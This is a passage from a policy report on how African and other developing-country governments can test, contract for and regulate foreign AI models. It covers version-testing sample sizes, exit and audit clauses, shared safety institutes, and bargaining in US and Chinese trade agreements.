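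Version changes are probably the commonest risk. Suppose the assistant answers 100,000 questions a month and the old version gets 2 per cent of them wrong. If a new version gets 4 per cent wrong, it will produce

100,000 × (0.04 − 0.02) = 2,000

more wrong answers a month. To catch this, the ministry has to test the new version before citizens use it. If it tries 200 questions on each version, it should expect about four errors from the old one and eight from the new one, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. With 2,000 different questions for each, the expected counts are 40 and 80, and the difference of two percentage points is nearly four times its standard error:

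√((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0054

If citizens write in five languages, the ministry needs to check 10,000 answers for every new version, which would take one caseworker 100 working days at 100 answers a day. The provider of a hosted model may set a deadline for moving to the new version, whereas a ministry with its own copy can keep using the old one until it finishes testing.

The cloud arrangement gives the ministry most of the same control. If the operator cuts off access, the ministry can take its copy of the model elsewhere, provided it also has a copy of its data and somewhere to host both. But if it uses an open model through the operator's ready-made service instead of installing its own copy, the operator may decide when to withdraw a version, much as with a closed model.

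A ministry that runs an AI model on its own servers is responsible for the model's safety. If somebody finds a way to make the model reveal claimants' personal details, the ministry has to find out about the flaw, then install and test a fix. The provider of a hosted model can fix such a flaw for every customer at once. A ministry with two overworked engineers may therefore be safer with a hosted model, even though it would depend more on the provider.

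The ministry's control can also endanger citizens. Segun and colleagues mention that the Nigerian government asked Twitter in 2022 for access that would let it delete posts. The government had to ask because a foreign company ran the system. If a government runs an assistant itself, officials could use the logs to identify critics without anyone outside noticing. The remedy is to give a court or an independent regulator the right to inspect the system, whoever runs it.

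The closest parallel in the finance record is Huawei's contracts to run Nigerian phone networks, and the evidence on them comes from a single field study. It describes Huawei steering operators towards its own equipment. It has no example of a company reading a customer's logs or switching off its service for political reasons, so those risks are inferred from how the technology works, not from past lending.

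### Who can test the models

The ministry's right to test is useful only if somebody can do the testing. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. As of August 2025, no African country had an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models, though Kenya had joined the international network of such institutes. Segun and colleagues list institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada.

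Most African countries have to rely on tests that an AI model's maker or a foreign government has run. Those tests can show whether a model helps people make weapons, which doesn't depend much on the country, but they won't show whether the model explains Kenyan pension rules correctly in Swahili.

African countries have teams that respond to cyberattacks, and these could be a starting point for testing AI models. A regulator could also recruit people trained by AI companies, much as a Nigerian phone operator hired former Huawei engineers. These recruits may be less useful to a regulator, though, because an engineer who can operate a model may not know how to design a test for it.

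A law can require testing before a country is ready for it. Kazakhstan lets owners of high-risk AI systems apply for a list of "trusted" systems, but private auditors must first examine each system (EY, 2025). The auditors follow rules for auditing information systems that date from June 2018, before the first widely used chatbots based on large language models. An auditor could follow those rules without ever testing the model's answers. Joining the list is also voluntary, according to AIPPI's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law*, so the riskiest systems may never be audited. The law is stricter about the government's own high-risk systems, which must meet the cybersecurity requirements for state systems (Mammadov, 2026, *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law*).

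### Remedies and the evidence for them

The cheapest remedy is a contract that makes it easier to leave a foreign provider. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, recommends "non-lock-in" clauses. Such a clause could require the provider to return all data in a format that rivals can read and to keep the service running for a year after notice.

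The switching-cost formula shows what an exit clause could be worth. If the clause cut the invented ministry's cost of leaving its cloud supplier from $12 million to $8 million, the most that the supplier could overcharge would fall from $2.4 million to

$8 million ÷ 5 = $1.6 million

a year, so the clause could save the ministry up to $4 million over the five years. The argument is sound, but nobody seems to have compared contracts with and without such clauses. Ethiopia's experience suggests that a right to leave would also need a rival supplier and, if the first one had provided credit, a new lender.

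An audit clause gives the customer the right to test a system, see its logs and learn about changes in advance. The American trade agreements leave some room for such clauses, since those with Malaysia and Bangladesh explicitly allow source code terms in negotiated contracts. The evidence for audit clauses is weaker than for exit clauses, because a customer without testers gains little from the right to test.

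Countries could share AI testers. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI safety institute, with tests in more than 25 African languages and an early warning system. Cai and Guan suggest that regions recognise one another's testing tools. If five countries used the same 2,000 questions to check a model's Swahili, each would pay a fifth of the cost, but they would need separate questions about pensions because their rules differ. There is no evidence yet on how well shared testing would work for AI. Technology projects between developing countries have a mixed record, which suggests that the institute would need a clear owner and a steady budget.

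Shared testing would also differ from the trade agreements, which require the partner to accept American assessments of American goods. Accepting them saves the partner money but gives it no skill in testing and no say in what the tests cover.

Having several funders should reduce each one's power, and the finance record offers some support for this. African countries with a Chinese funder received slightly fewer World Bank conditions, although that result is fragile. Cai and Guan want a multilateral fund for AI capacity building, and the Oxford proposal to limit each contributor to 20 per cent of the votes would suit such a fund. No such fund exists to evaluate, but it would probably help more with training and public computing centres than with a cloud contract that a ministry has already signed.

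DFRLab recommends that democracies offer infrastructure "without hardware dependency", fellowships for officials, and a clearinghouse for data protection laws, AI audits and open-source tools. The open-source tools would help a ministry regardless of who paid for them. Sharing model laws is riskier, because a government with few lawyers may adopt the template it receives, and democracies competing with China would have chosen the templates. Including laws from several regions, with notes on what each costs to enforce, would reduce that risk.

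Cai and Guan also recommend that countries with weak institutions introduce AI rules in phases. A government could start with the systems its own ministries buy, where it can write requirements into contracts, and regulate private companies later. This answers the criticism that poor countries copy laws they can't enforce. However, a provider can use the delay to win customers whom the later rules would then disrupt.

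### Whether recipients already use the rivalry

Some observers think this discussion underestimates recipient countries. Cai and Guan argue that developing countries have "limited but meaningful agency", which they use by acting through regional groups, adapting global principles to local conditions and, in the stronger countries, writing their own rules. On this view, competition between China and the United States is an opportunity for them.

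Southeast Asia is the best example. Malaysia signed its American agreement on 26 October 2025, and two days later it and the rest of ASEAN signed an upgraded trade pact with China. That pact covers the digital economy and cooperation on standards, and was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to *China-ASEAN FTA 3.0 to take effect* (Global Times, 2026). In November 2026 ASEAN's members also signed a digital agreement with common rules on data, payments, cybersecurity and AI (Cepeda, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, 2026). A government controlled by one power would probably not have signed all three.

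Signing agreements with every power doesn't show that a country got good terms from any of them. Malaysia escaped its American commitments mainly because of an American court ruling. According to a photo caption in *How the United States Used Tariff Deals to Weaken Tech Regulation* (Rudnitzki, Pradipta and colleagues, 2026), Indonesia's president signed on 19 February 2026, one day before that ruling. Indonesia therefore gave up its local content rules for tariff relief whose legal basis was about to disappear. The American clauses on digital agreements with other countries are also an attempt to discourage countries from playing one power against the other.

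Rivalry also helps some countries much more than others. Brazil could resist American pressure because it has a large market and domestic support for its bill. According to Cai and Guan, many small island states depend heavily on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. A small country may be able to choose between two offers but lack the staff to improve either.

Bargaining seems to have won some concessions in the trade agreements, though mostly small ones. Malaysia's agreement has a footnote recognising its right to regulate in the public interest. Cambodia's, signed the same day, has no such footnote, so Malaysia probably asked for it. Indonesia has to "communicate" with Washington about certain digital agreements, while Malaysia and Cambodia have to "consult". But all ten partners accepted the ban on digital discrimination and the limits on source code, the clauses most likely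 to matter to an AI regulator.
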